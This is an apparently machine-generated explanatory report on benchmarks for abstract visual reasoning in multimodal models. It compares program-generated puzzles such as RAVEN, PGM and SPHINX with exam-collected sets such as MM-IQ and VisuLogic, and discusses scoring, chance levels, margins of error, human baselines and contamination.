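# Abstract visual reasoning benchmarks for multimodal models: generated puzzles and collected exam problems

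## What abstract visual puzzles are and how models are tested on them

Abstract visual reasoning is the ability to find a rule in a set of shapes or patterns and apply it to a new case. Psychologists have long used such puzzles to test people because solving them takes little language or schooling. AI researchers now use them too, in benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for vision-language models. These models, also called multimodal models, take images and text as input and answer in text.

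The best-known kind of puzzle is the matrix, a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. For example, the top row might hold a small triangle, a small square and a small circle, the middle row a medium square, circle and triangle, and the bottom row a large circle, a large triangle and an empty cell. The figures also vary in shade, from 1 (palest) to 5 (black). The shades are 1, 1, 2 in the top row and 1, 2, 3 in the middle row, and the bottom row starts 2, 2. Each row has every shape once, so the missing figure is a square. Size stays the same along a row, so the square is large. The third shade in each row is the sum of the first two, so the square's shade is 4. These three rules come from a sample puzzle in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022).

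The puzzle has four answer options: a large square of shade 4, a large square of shade 3, a medium square of shade 4 and a large circle of shade 4. The last three are wrong options, called distractors. Each breaks exactly one rule, so a solver who misses one rule is left with two candidates and has to guess.

### The main formats

Matrices in this style usually have up to eight answer options, and their rules can be logical as well as arithmetic. In one logical rule, a triangle appears in the third cell of a row only where both earlier cells have one. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's companion survey, *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022), catalogues the other formats.

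In a sequence puzzle, the solver sees a line of figures and picks the next one. The rule can be hard to spot. *MM-IQ* (Cai, Yang and Hu, 2025), a benchmark built largely from Chinese civil service exams, includes an item whose figures seem to have little in common, but each has seven points where lines cross. The correct answer is the only option that also has seven.

An odd-one-out puzzle shows a complete set of figures, one of which breaks the pattern. In one collection, each puzzle has four to six figures, and all but one share up to three properties out of colour, rotation, shape and size. The designers also have to make sure that no other group of the same size shares as many properties, or a second answer would be just as good.

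Visual analogies have the form "A is to B as C is to D", and the solver has to apply the rule from one row to a different kind of content in another. For example, the top row might show shapes in various positions, with a shape in the third panel wherever either of the first two panels has one. The bottom row then shows lines of different types, and the missing third panel should contain every line type found in either of the first two. In the harder versions, every option completes the bottom row by some rule, but only one follows the rule of the top row.

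In Bongard problems, which come from a 1970 book by Mikhail Bongard, the solver sees six images on the left and six on the right and has to say in words what separates them, such as shapes with a smooth border, or a horizontal "neck" against a vertical one. They are hard for people. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, cite an earlier study in which the average person solved about 47 of 99. There are no answer options, so guessing rarely works, but somebody has to judge the answers. Langenfeld and colleagues used two human raters and accepted a rule only if both agreed. Other researchers have the solver sort new images into the left or right group instead, which is easier to mark but also easier to guess.

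In paper-folding puzzles, a sheet is folded and punched with holes, and the solver works out where the holes will be once it is unfolded. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) creates wrong answer options by mirroring, adding, removing or moving a hole. *MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses an open-ended version and found that models struggled with the mirror symmetry even when they got the order of unfolding right.

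In solid-view puzzles, which are closely related, the solver sees a drawing of a solid and picks its view from above, its cross-section, or the flat net that folds into it. In a top-view item from *MM-IQ*, the right option shows a hidden hollow cylinder in dotted lines, and a wrong option leaves it out. A variant in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) shows two pictures of an object and three flat projections, one of which does not match the object.

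It is debatable whether these last two formats belong with the rest. A matrix requires the solver to discover the rule, whereas in paper folding the solver already knows the rule (fold, punch, unfold) and has to carry it out. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate ability, spatial visualization, and object to benchmarks that group it under general reasoning. Collections of exam-style puzzles tend to include it anyway. In *VisuLogic*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,000 puzzles from public websites, of which 23.1% are spatial, so the overall score averages performance on two rather different skills.

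### From tests for people to tests of general models

The matrix format comes from the psychologist John Raven, whose hand-made Progressive Matrices became a standard test for people, partly because scores on them correlate with general intelligence. Raven's original set was too small to train the neural networks of the 2010s, so researchers generated two large sets by computer, PGM in 2018 and RAVEN in 2019. They trained a network on most of the puzzles and tested it on the rest, and some networks outscored people on the simpler sets.

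Cao, Lai and colleagues (2024) argued in *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?* that this arrangement is ill-posed, because a matrix test measures reasoning only when the test-taker has had no prior training, and these networks have practised on tens of thousands of similar matrices. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing general vision-language models zero-shot, which means giving the model a puzzle and a short instruction but no practice set. When Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, this way, it scored 30.2% on a set of matrices with four options and 19.2% on RAVEN matrices with eight, compared with human scores of 69.2% and 84.4%.

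Most of the benchmarks in this report follow the zero-shot approach, which assumes that the model has had no practice with such puzzles. Nobody outside the companies that develop the models can fully check this assumption.

### How a model gets its score

The tester puts the puzzle and its lettered options into one image, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) does with RAVEN matrices, and adds the question as a line of text. *VisuLogic* instructs the model to reason step by step and then give a single letter in a fixed format. A program extracts the letter and compares it with the correct answer in the benchmark's answer key. Accuracy is the share of items (puzzles with their question, options and marked answer) on which the two match.

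Models sometimes ramble and never give an answer letter. Cai and colleagues count such responses as wrong, while Jin, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Vis2State*, follow the VisualPuzzles benchmark and pick an option at random for the model. Counting them as wrong helps explain how a model can score below chance. A small LLaVA model scored 19.4% on the four-option items of *MM-IQ*, where random guessing would average 25%.

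The answer length that testers allow may matter more. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while their shared script capped the other models accessed through company APIs at 1,024. Sol averaged 70.9% on their abstract puzzles, against 47.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 41.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that lead probably reflects greater ability, but some may come from the higher token limit, which gave Sol more room to reason.

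Accuracy should also be compared with chance, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 12.5% with eight. GPT-4o scored 30.2% with four options and 19.2% with eight, or 5.2 and 6.7 points above chance, so relative to chance it did slightly better with eight. An uneven answer key can also raise the score a model can get without solving the puzzles. In *VisuLogic*, the correct option is B for 26.7% of the items, so a model that always answered B would have beaten GPT-4o's 26.3%.

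Then there is sampling error. A benchmark is a sample of the puzzles that its makers could have used, and with a different sample the score would come out a little different. For a score p on n items, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 28.0% on the 1,000 items of *VisuLogic* in 2025. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 1000), or about 2.8 points, which gives a range of 25.2% to 30.8%. The bottom of this range is just above the 25% chance level, and always answering B would give a score well within it.

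Even a top score slightly above chance can overstate a model's ability when many models are tested. Xu and colleagues tested 28 models. If all of them had been guessing, the odds would be about even that at least one would score high enough to look better than chance by this standard. At least three reached 28%, which is more than luck would usually produce, so these models probably had some ability, though very little.

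Larger benchmarks have smaller margins of error, but the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. On the 2,710 items of *MM-IQ*, the best model scored 27.5% with a margin of about 1.7 points, which is clearly above chance but not by a useful amount. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1% on 255 human-written puzzles, with a 95% interval from 60.6% to 71.7%. A three-point lead on a set of that size is weak evidence about which model is better.

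Scores have risen a lot since those first results. In a comparison Jin and colleagues published in November 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 43.5% on *VisuLogic* and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.8%. Their own system, in which a model inspects the image with tools and then writes a program to solve the puzzle, scored 49.1%. Humans scored 51.4%. The last two scores each have a margin of error of about three points, so the best system and the human group are too close to rank on this benchmark.

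### What the human baseline is a baseline of

A human baseline is a particular group's score on the same items, so it depends on who was tested and under what conditions. The 51.4% on *VisuLogic* came from 100 graduate students in science and engineering, who each answered ten items with two to five minutes for each. For *VRIQ*, twenty unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 55 each answered thirty items with no time limit and got 90.3% of the abstract ones right.

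Science students are presumably no worse at such puzzles than the public, so the gap of nearly forty points must come mostly from differences in the puzzles and the time limits. The way puzzles were selected also contributes. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept a puzzle only if two annotators, working separately, reached the same unique answer. This filter raises the human score by removing puzzles on which people disagree.

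Human scores vary widely across the other sets. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (Sule, Ince and colleagues, 2026) combines several of them and lists human averages of 91% for PuzzleVQA, 75% for VisualPuzzles and 51% for *MM-IQ*. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) draws partly on Chinese civil service exams. On its spatial items, people scored 71.6% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 43.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9% on the abstract half of *VRIQ*, which is above the human baseline for *VisuLogic* but almost twenty points below the one for *VRIQ*. A claim that a model has reached human level on visual puzzles should therefore include the name of the benchmark and preferably the time limit.

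### Where the items come from

The puzzles come from three sources. Some are made by a generator, a program that samples rules and shapes, draws the puzzle and computes its answer. Wang and colleagues built eleven of their twelve tasks this way. Exam-sourced puzzles come from existing tests for people or from practice books for those tests, and most of *MM-IQ* comes from China's National Civil Servants Examination. People also write new puzzles for the benchmark itself, such as the 603 in *VRIQ* that use pictures of everyday objects. Benchmarks often combine sources, and the abstract half of *VRIQ* uses all three.

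The argument over which source is best depends largely on three ideas. The first is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *MM-IQ* has a small group of items with real objects, one of which starts with a row showing a hat, roller skates and gloves (things to wear). GPT-4o got 50% of that group right, compared with 26.9% of the whole benchmark. Cai and colleagues suspect that outside knowledge helps on these items. If so, the items partly measure whether a model knows what gloves are for. The group makes up under 2% of the benchmark, so it barely affects the overall score, but a score for that category alone would be misleading.

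A shortcut is a way to reach the answer marked correct without using the rule the item is meant to test. The matrix at the start of this section has one. Three of its four options are large, three are squares and three have shade 4, and only the correct option has all three majority features, so it can be picked without looking at the grid. The first version of RAVEN had this flaw. Accuracy cannot reveal it, because the marking program checks only the letter. Sule and colleagues found models that reached the right option through badly flawed reasoning, and others that had the logic right but chose the wrong option.

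Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Exam puzzles sit on public websites, and companies train their models on enormous amounts of text and images from such sites, usually without publishing a list of sources. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed the shapes, counts or styling of the exam items they borrowed but kept the rules. They concede that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Having memorised the original picture would not help a model solve the altered version, but having seen hundreds of puzzles with the same rule still might.

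## The case for puzzles generated by a program

Some researchers prefer generated puzzles partly because they are easy to replace. If a fixed set of puzzles leaks into training data, its makers have to write or collect new ones. With a generator, they can change the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) and get a new set with the same rules. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) lists four advantages of generated puzzles: unlimited scale, adjustable difficulty, exact reproducibility and known answers.

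The main advantage of generated puzzles is probably that their answers are known. Anyone who takes a puzzle from an exam book has to trust the printed answer or solve the puzzle again. A generator starts from the rule, and the answer follows from it. Some benchmarks add a separate check. *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) pairs each puzzle with a program that confirms that exactly one answer fits the rule, and *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) has a verifier that recomputes the answer from the picture's underlying data.

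The program can also record how it made each puzzle. Medeiros stores the seed, the difficulty settings and the exact fault in each distractor. A researcher can then find patterns that an accuracy score would not reveal, for example that a model often picks maze paths that run through walls but rarely picks paths with gaps.

Generated puzzles also take little work to produce in large numbers. Medeiros, an independent researcher, is the sole author of a benchmark with 6,000 puzzles, whereas two annotators had to solve every puzzle that went into *VRIQ*. Writing a good generator takes time, but producing another thousand puzzles then takes almost no extra work.

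The program does have to generate good puzzles. Małkiński and Mańdziuk want them to look varied, come in several levels of difficulty and each have only one answer that a minimal set of rules can justify. They describe an early user study with 24 people, in which generated matrices were statistically indistinguishable from Raven's. This result is encouraging, but a study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

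### How RAVEN builds a matrix

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) generated 70,000 matrices for *RAVEN*, 10,000 in each of seven layouts. In the simplest layout, each cell has a single figure in the centre. In another, a large shape encloses a two-by-two grid of smaller ones.

Every figure has a type (its shape), a size and a colour (a shade of grey), and every cell has a number of figures in certain positions. The program picks a rule for these attributes from a list of four:

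- Constant: the value stays the same along the row.
- Progression: the value goes up or down by one or two at each step.
- Arithmetic: the third value is the sum of the first two, or their difference.
- Distribute three: every row has the same three values in a different order.

The program then rules out any figures that these rules could not apply to, chooses starting values at random and fills in the rows.

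Suppose it has picked the single-figure layout, with a progression of +1 for size, distribute three for type and addition for shade. Size and shade both run from 1 to 5. The first size in a row can therefore be 3 at most, and the first two shades can add up to no more than 5. One possible result is this matrix:

| First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|
| triangle, size 1, shade 1 | square, size 2, shade 2 | circle, size 3, shade 3 |
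| square, size 2, shade 2 | circle, size 3, shade 2 | triangle, size 4, shade 4 |
| circle, size 3, shade 1 | triangle, size 4, shade 4 | ? |

The program works out the last cell the same way as the others. The first two sizes in the row are 3 and 4, so the third is 5. The row already has a circle and a triangle, so the third figure is a square. The first two shades are 1 and 4, and the third is their sum, 5. The answer is a black square of the largest size.

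The solver has to work backwards from the eight visible figures to the rules, which is harder. In the top row, the shades 1, 2 and 3 could be either a progression or a sum. Only the second row, with 2, 2 and 4, rules out the progression.

RAVEN has eight answer options, so the program next makes seven wrong ones, called distractors, each by changing one attribute of the right answer. A distractor might be a square of size 4 and shade 5, or a circle of size 5 and shade 5. This method created the majority-feature shortcut, which other researchers removed in a later version called I-RAVEN. Finally, the program draws the eight visible cells and the eight options.

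Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solver that receives the values and rules as data instead of pictures. It counts how many rules each option satisfies and picks the option that satisfies the most. It got every matrix right, which shows that only one option satisfies all the intended rules. However, a person might find another rule that favours a different option.

The three rules in the example are enough to generate 324,000 matrices, because there are 27 ways to choose the starting sizes of the three rows, 1,000 ways to choose the shades and 12 ways to arrange the shapes. But a solver who knows the rules for one of these matrices knows the rules for all of them, which is why critics say that generated puzzles lack variety.

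### PGM and its logical rules

PGM uses a different set of rules. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) define each matrix by one to four triples of a relation, an object and an attribute. For instance, the triple [progression, shape, size] makes the shapes get bigger along the rows or down the columns.

The five relations are progression, consistent union, and the logical relations OR, AND and XOR. Progression is also in RAVEN, and "consistent union" is another name for distribute three. When applied to position, OR puts a shape in the third cell wherever at least one of the first two cells has one, AND wherever both do, and XOR wherever exactly one does. The object can be a shape or a line pattern behind the shapes. Some combinations make no sense, such as a progression of line types, which left Barrett and colleagues with 29 usable triples.

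According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), the shapes and lines in a PGM matrix are independent of each other. When both follow rules, the solver in effect has two puzzles to solve in one picture.

Zhang and colleagues criticise PGM as large but limited, with an average of 1.37 rules per matrix compared with 6.29 in RAVEN. The comparison is a little unfair, because "constant" counts as a rule in RAVEN but not in PGM. RAVEN's average is also higher because layouts with two parts, such as an outer shape and the figures inside it, have a set of rules for each part.

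PGM's main strength is that it lets researchers control what a network sees before it is tested. It comes in eight versions of 1.42 million matrices each, and in seven of them the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in one specified way. In one version, the network trains only on the lower half of the range of sizes and shades. Barrett and colleagues' best network scored 69.3% on new matrices from that half and 17.2% on matrices from the upper half, where guessing would score 12.5%. In another version, the network trains on every other value and is tested on the values in between. Its score fell much less in that version, from 79.0% to 64.4%. The network had learned something about progressions that it could apply only within the range of values it was trained on.

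To run such a test on an exam collection, somebody would first have to label every puzzle with its rules. But Barrett and colleagues could run their test only because they chose the training data. Outside researchers can't choose the training data for a commercial vision-language model, so they can use a generator only to vary the test.

### Generators for vision-language models

PuzzleVQA has 2,000 puzzles made from 20 templates. Four of its ten categories test a single concept (number, colour, shape or size) and the other six combine two. AlgoPuzzleVQA, from the same research group, has 1,800 puzzles in 18 families, including mazes, the Tower of Hanoi and pushing a box to a goal. Many of these puzzles have rules the solver already knows, so they test planning more than discovering a rule.

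Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?*, gave both sets to successive OpenAI models, first with answer options and then without. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, with the o-series models at their highest reasoning setting:

| Model | PuzzleVQA, with options | PuzzleVQA, without | AlgoPuzzleVQA, with options | AlgoPuzzleVQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0 | 38.5 | 25.4 | 16.5 |
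| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 46.8 | 30.9 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 74.2 | 63.6 | 35.9 | 26.1 |
| o1 | 78.9 | 66.2 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| o3 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 62.3 | 42.8 |
| o4-mini | 85.7 | 80.3 | 65.4 | 45.1 |

Each puzzle comes with a computed answer, so the researchers could remove the multiple-choice options and still mark the responses. Every model did worse without the options, sometimes much worse. On the clock puzzles, o3 scored 98% with options and 25% without.

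Both sets are now close to solved. In Jin and colleagues' comparison of November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.2% on PuzzleVQA and 82.3% on AlgoPuzzleVQA. As part of their tool-using system, it reached 93.3% and 97.8%, with a perfect score in 14 of the 18 algorithmic families. (GPT-5.2 is an odd exception to the upward trend, with 67.3% and 54.6%. The comparison gives no reasoning setting for it, so it may have run at a low one.)

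That is far above the system's 49.1% on the collected puzzles of *VisuLogic*, and the gap may point to a weakness of generated puzzles. If a program can compute the answer when it makes the puzzle, a model that writes programs can often compute it too, as long as it reads the picture correctly.

SPHINX, by Alam and colleagues, is broader and separates what a puzzle looks like from the rule behind it. Its library has 25 motifs, including gears, crescents, clocks and letters, and five kinds of tiled grid. The generator combines these with 25 tasks, so a mirror-symmetry puzzle might use gears one time and letters the next. The benchmark has 100 puzzles per task. Some tasks, such as matching a pie chart to a bar chart, involve no hidden rule.

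The *Appendix to SPHINX* describes how the program generates wrong options for each task. In one sequence task, several columns of shapes each follow their own arithmetic progression. Each wrong option alters a single column, and the program increases the change until it is large enough to see. In a task about fitting pieces together, every wrong option has the same area as the right one, so a model can't find the answer by counting squares.

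In 2025, GPT-5 scored 51.1% on SPHINX, compared with 75.8% for people. The gap varied widely by task. GPT-5 scored 14% at finding the length of a coloured line along the edges of a grid, while people scored 86.4%. GPT-5 did better than people at counting all the squares or triangles inside a larger figure (76% to 55.2%), probably in part because the participants had no pencil and paper. The human scores for single tasks are rough because the study had 32 participants with at most 25 problems each, so each task got no more than about 32 answers.

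Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) took a similar approach to Bongard problems in *RuleForge*, generating 108,797 of them, compared with 100 in the original collection. Each of the 62 basic rules has a description in words, a program that creates scenes and another that checks whether a scene follows the rule. If a rule has two conditions, such as that more shapes are outlined than filled and that the largest shape contains the smallest, the generator includes counterexamples that meet only one, so the solver has to find both.

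Because the rule behind each puzzle is recorded, the testers could also ask a model to state it and check the answer. On the rule types that also appear in the training set, GPT-6 Sol picked the right rule from a list 68.8% of the time but stated it correctly in its own words only 21.3% of the time. A small language model graded these explanations and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample, so grading errors are unlikely to account for most of the gap. The multiple-choice options were less reliable than the pictures. A language model had proposed many of the incorrect answer choices, and a manual check of 1,000 test problems found 34 with an ambiguous or invalid option.

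### Puzzles with a drawn answer

Some newer benchmarks have the model draw the solution, which removes the answer options. TACIT, by Medeiros, offers both formats, so a model either picks one of five images or produces its own. Its 6,000 puzzles span three levels of difficulty and ten tasks, including mazes, Raven-style matrices, graph colouring, and telling whether a tangled loop is really knotted.

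Image-processing code then checks the drawing. For a maze, the code finds the path's blue pixels and assigns them to grid cells. It then checks that the path starts and ends in the right places, stays on open cells and has no gaps. Any valid path passes, even if it differs from the stored solution. For a matrix, the drawn cell must have a similarity of at least 0.997 to the correct image, where 1 means identical. This test is objective but strict, so a model that finds the right figure but draws it slightly too small might fail.

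The multiple-choice version has a possible flaw. Each distractor in the matrix task changes one attribute of the answer, such as shape, colour, rotation or count. If the four distractors each change a different attribute, the right answer is the option with the most common features, as in RAVEN. The drawing version avoids this problem.

*GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) relies entirely on drawing. Its 2,005 problems, some collected from public sources and some generated, fall into 12 groups, including Sudoku, tangrams, board games and matchstick equations. The model must draw the solution without changing the rest of the picture. In a matchstick puzzle, for instance, it must move exactly the permitted number of sticks and leave a correct equation.

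Seedream 5.0 Pro did best of the three image generators tested, averaging 40.57 points out of 100 across the groups. Nano Banana 2.0 averaged 32.37 and GPT Image 2 averaged 29.41. Seedream scored 96.15 on the Sudoku puzzles, which are only four by four. Mazes and matchsticks were generally among the models' worst groups.

These scores lack one of the main benefits of program-generated puzzles, because a program can check only the Sudoku and nonogram grids, 228 of the 2,005 problems. Zhao and colleagues had another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the rest. It ranked the three generators in the same order as human graders did but scored each about three points higher. Another candidate judge, Qwen3-VL, scored them about 19 points too high on average. The ranking is probably sound, but the exact scores depend on the judge.

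### Changing one factor at a time

A program can generate puzzles that differ in only one way, whereas hard and easy puzzles collected from exams may differ in many.

Barrett and colleagues made two versions of PGM. In the standard version, attributes that no rule governs vary at random, so the solver has to work out which ones to ignore. In the other, those attributes stay the same throughout the matrix. The best network got 78.3% right without the random variation and 62.6% with it, so irrelevant detail alone lowered its accuracy by almost 16 percentage points.

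Zhang and colleagues meant to give RAVEN a similar feature by adding two "noise" attributes, one of which is the rotation of the figures. But according to *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), these attributes add no real difficulty, because their values always happen to fit one of RAVEN's rules and don't make any answer option look better or worse than the others.

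Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, therefore added attributes with truly random values. They presented each matrix as text, with ten cells per row and up to 1,000 possible values per attribute, and raised the number of irrelevant attributes step by step. Two reasoning models of the time had these accuracies, in percent:

| Irrelevant attributes | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
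|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| 3 | 75.6 | 80.2 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 77.0 |

The score for o3-mini fell fairly steadily, by 11.2 points in total, even though its answers grew from about 7,200 tokens to 13,700. R1 lost only 5.8 points, mostly when the first irrelevant attribute was added. The small changes after that could easily be chance.

They also varied how certain the values were, replacing each exact value with a spread of possible values that put as little as 51% of the probability on the right one. With no irrelevant attributes, this lowered o3-mini's score to 75.6% and R1's to 63.0%. With both factors at full strength, o3-mini scored 17.0% and R1 scored 23.2%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. If the two effects simply added up, the scores would have been about 64% and 57%. They could tell that the combination caused most of the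 drop only because they controlled the two factors separately.

Since these matrices were text, the results don't measure how well a model perceives images. The evidence from images is less precise but supports the same conclusion. Alam and colleagues defined a difficulty scale for 17 of their tasks, based on features such as the number of shapes or the size of the grid, and every model they compared did worse on the hard puzzles.

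The kind of attribute can affect accuracy even more than the number of attributes. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini scored 96–97% when the rule was a uniform colour. When the rule was a uniform orientation, models scored between 19% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy also fell on puzzles that combined several attributes.

PuzzleVQA shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. On its multiple-choice version, o3 got 99.5% on puzzles about numbers and 87.5% on puzzles about size, but only 45.0% on puzzles that combined the two. It did much better on puzzles that combined size and shape, scoring 97.0%. The 20 templates cover ten categories, or about two each, so a single awkward template could be responsible for the low score. A researcher could test this by writing more templates that combine numbers and size, without changing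 the rules.

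## The case for problems collected from exams

A generator produces only the kinds of puzzle it was programmed to make. Cai and colleagues built *MM-IQ* to address this limitation. They found that programs had produced most existing sets of abstract puzzles, and that these sets were large but had little variety. By their count, the earlier sets tested about three kinds of reasoning each. MARVEL tested the most, with five, but had only 770 puzzles.

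Researchers collected puzzles from China's National Civil Servants Examination instead of generating them. The exam tests applicants for government jobs on critical thinking and problem-solving. Its writers have a reason to vary their puzzles, because a rule that everyone has seen in last year's paper no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones.

The argument is stronger against the older generated sets than against generators in general. Cai and colleagues compared *MM-IQ* with sets such as RAVEN, and could not include SPHINX, a generated set with 25 tasks that came out later the same year. Their way of counting categories also favours their own benchmark, because they extended MARVEL's list to eight categories and then collected puzzles to fill all eight.

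### How Cai and colleagues built MM-IQ

They started with publicly available questions from the exam. Two annotators removed the low-quality ones and kept a puzzle only if solving it required abstract reasoning about the picture. They then sorted the puzzles into eight kinds of reasoning. The last column below shows the 2025 scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested.

| Kind of reasoning | What the solver works with | Correct, % |
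|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | numbers of points, lines or angles, or sums with printed numbers | 29.5 |
| 2D geometry | symmetry and other properties of flat figures, or pieces that fit together | 26.6 |
| 3D geometry | views, assembly and cross-sections of solids | 24.4 |
| Logical operation | AND, OR and XOR between figures | 23.4 |
| Temporal movement | figures that shift, rotate or flip | 25.7 |
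| Spatial relationship | positions of figures relative to each other | 27.7 |
| Visual instruction | arrows, dots or lines that show where to look | 35.6 |
| Concrete object | real things such as vases, leaves or animals | 42.1 |

More puzzles were added for the rare kinds, but visual instruction and concrete objects still each make up less than 2% of the benchmark, while mathematics makes up 34.5%. Those two small shares correspond to 45 and 38 puzzles, so Claude's scores on them have margins of error of about 14 and 16 points. Its 35.6% on visual instruction could easily be luck.

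Cai and colleagues then removed duplicates. They first used MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a file into a short code, which is always the same for identical files. They deleted one puzzle from any pair with the same image code and the same text. But changing a single pixel changes the code completely, so MD5 misses a puzzle that two websites have saved at different sizes. To catch these, the team also compared the information that came with each puzzle, and annotators checked the pairs that seemed suspiciously similar.

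Annotators extracted the answer to each puzzle so that a program could mark the responses. GPT-4 translated the questions and answers from Chinese into English, and people checked every translation. The finished benchmark has 2,710 puzzles in both languages.

None of the seven models tested in 2025 did much better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.49%, followed by QVQ-72B-Preview (26.94%), GPT-4o (26.87%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (26.86%). These scores are too close to rank. If a model solves some of the puzzles and guesses on the rest, a score of 27.49% means it solves about 3%.

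Cai and colleagues describe logical operations as the hardest of the eight categories for models, with an average score of 23.7%. However, guessing would give 25%, and the average for 3D geometry was 25.0%. When models are guessing on nearly everything, small differences between categories don't show which kinds of reasoning are hard for them.

### How VisuLogic differs

Xu and colleagues collected their 1,000 puzzles from websites and automated more of the work. A script controlled a web browser, downloaded the pages and extracted each question with its answer. Other scripts removed the web formatting and stored everything in the same format. The team then discarded puzzles with missing or broken images.

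To find duplicates, the researchers looked for overlapping text and used perceptual hashing, which computes a code from an image's general appearance instead of its exact data. A resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same code as the original, so this method catches copies that MD5 would miss. However, different puzzles drawn in the same style can also get similar codes and be mistaken for duplicates. People reviewed every remaining puzzle.

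Annotators tagged each puzzle with the reasoning it required, and the team merged the tags into five categories: quantity, space, position, attributes (such as symmetry) and style (such as overlaying one figure on another). A sixth category, "other", includes puzzles with letters and other symbols.

Quantity puzzles make up 35.3% of *VisuLogic*, and mathematics problems make up 34.5% of *MM-IQ*. About a third of the overall score on either benchmark therefore depends on counting things like points, lines and angles.

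Most models scored under 30% on *VisuLogic* in 2025. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro scored 28.1%, and a model that Xu and colleagues trained on similar puzzles reached 31.1%.

### Scores since 2025

For a while, newer models barely improved on *VisuLogic*. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 28.5% even at high reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, scored 32.6%. But two other 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the mid-forties, and ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists 47.4% for Seed 2.0 Pro.

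The highest score comes from Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, who changed how the model sees the puzzle. Their system first resizes the picture according to how much fine detail it contains. When the model asks to zoom in on a part, the system shows the enlarged part together with the whole picture, so that the model doesn't lose track of where the part belongs. These are the *VisuLogic* accuracies of four models, in percent:

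| Model | Plain picture | Resized picture | Resized picture and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 47.1 | 60.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 39.4 | 52.3 | 58.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39.7 | 45.8 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.0 | 42.7 | 46.7 |

Three of the four models ended up scoring higher than Xu and colleagues' human group, which scored 51.4%, and Kimi-K3 beat it by 14 points. Judging by the exact percentages, Zhan and colleagues probably used 400 of the 1,000 puzzles and ran each model three times. A sample of that size has a margin of error of almost five points, well below Kimi-K3's lead. The sample doesn't seem unusually easy, because Jin and colleagues got similar scores when they tested two of the same models without tools (35.5% for DeepSeek and 36.2% for GLM).

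Resizing the pictures raised Kimi-K3's score by 13 points, even though resizing adds no information. So the low scores of earlier models may partly reflect how testers presented the puzzles.

There are fewer recent scores for *MM-IQ*. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 33% for models. Researchers still use *MM-IQ*, for example in *MCD* (2026), which calls it a frequent choice for testing abstract reasoning. In early 2025 the leading models scored almost the same on *MM-IQ* as on *VisuLogic*, and the puzzles are similar, so today's best models would probably score well above 33%, perhaps in the forties or higher.

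### Collections with wider sources

Many of the 1,168 puzzles in *VISUALPUZZLES* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) are logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, which the team translated by hand. Others come from textbooks, puzzle websites and existing benchmarks, and some are new questions about pictures from large image collections. The team gave every puzzle four answer options and removed any question that required advanced mathematics or specialist knowledge.

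They also tested whether this filter had worked by having GPT-4o list the facts a solver would need for 50 of their puzzles and for 50 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems. The puzzles needed an average of 1.1 facts, compared with 3.9 for the MMMU questions. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

Seventy college-level volunteers provided the human scores, averaging 78 seconds per puzzle. Their median score was 75.0%, and the 5th percentile was 57.5%. In 2025, the best model, o4-mini, scored 57.0%, just below the 5th percentile. By November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 73.5%, and the tool-using system of Jin and colleagues had matched the human median.

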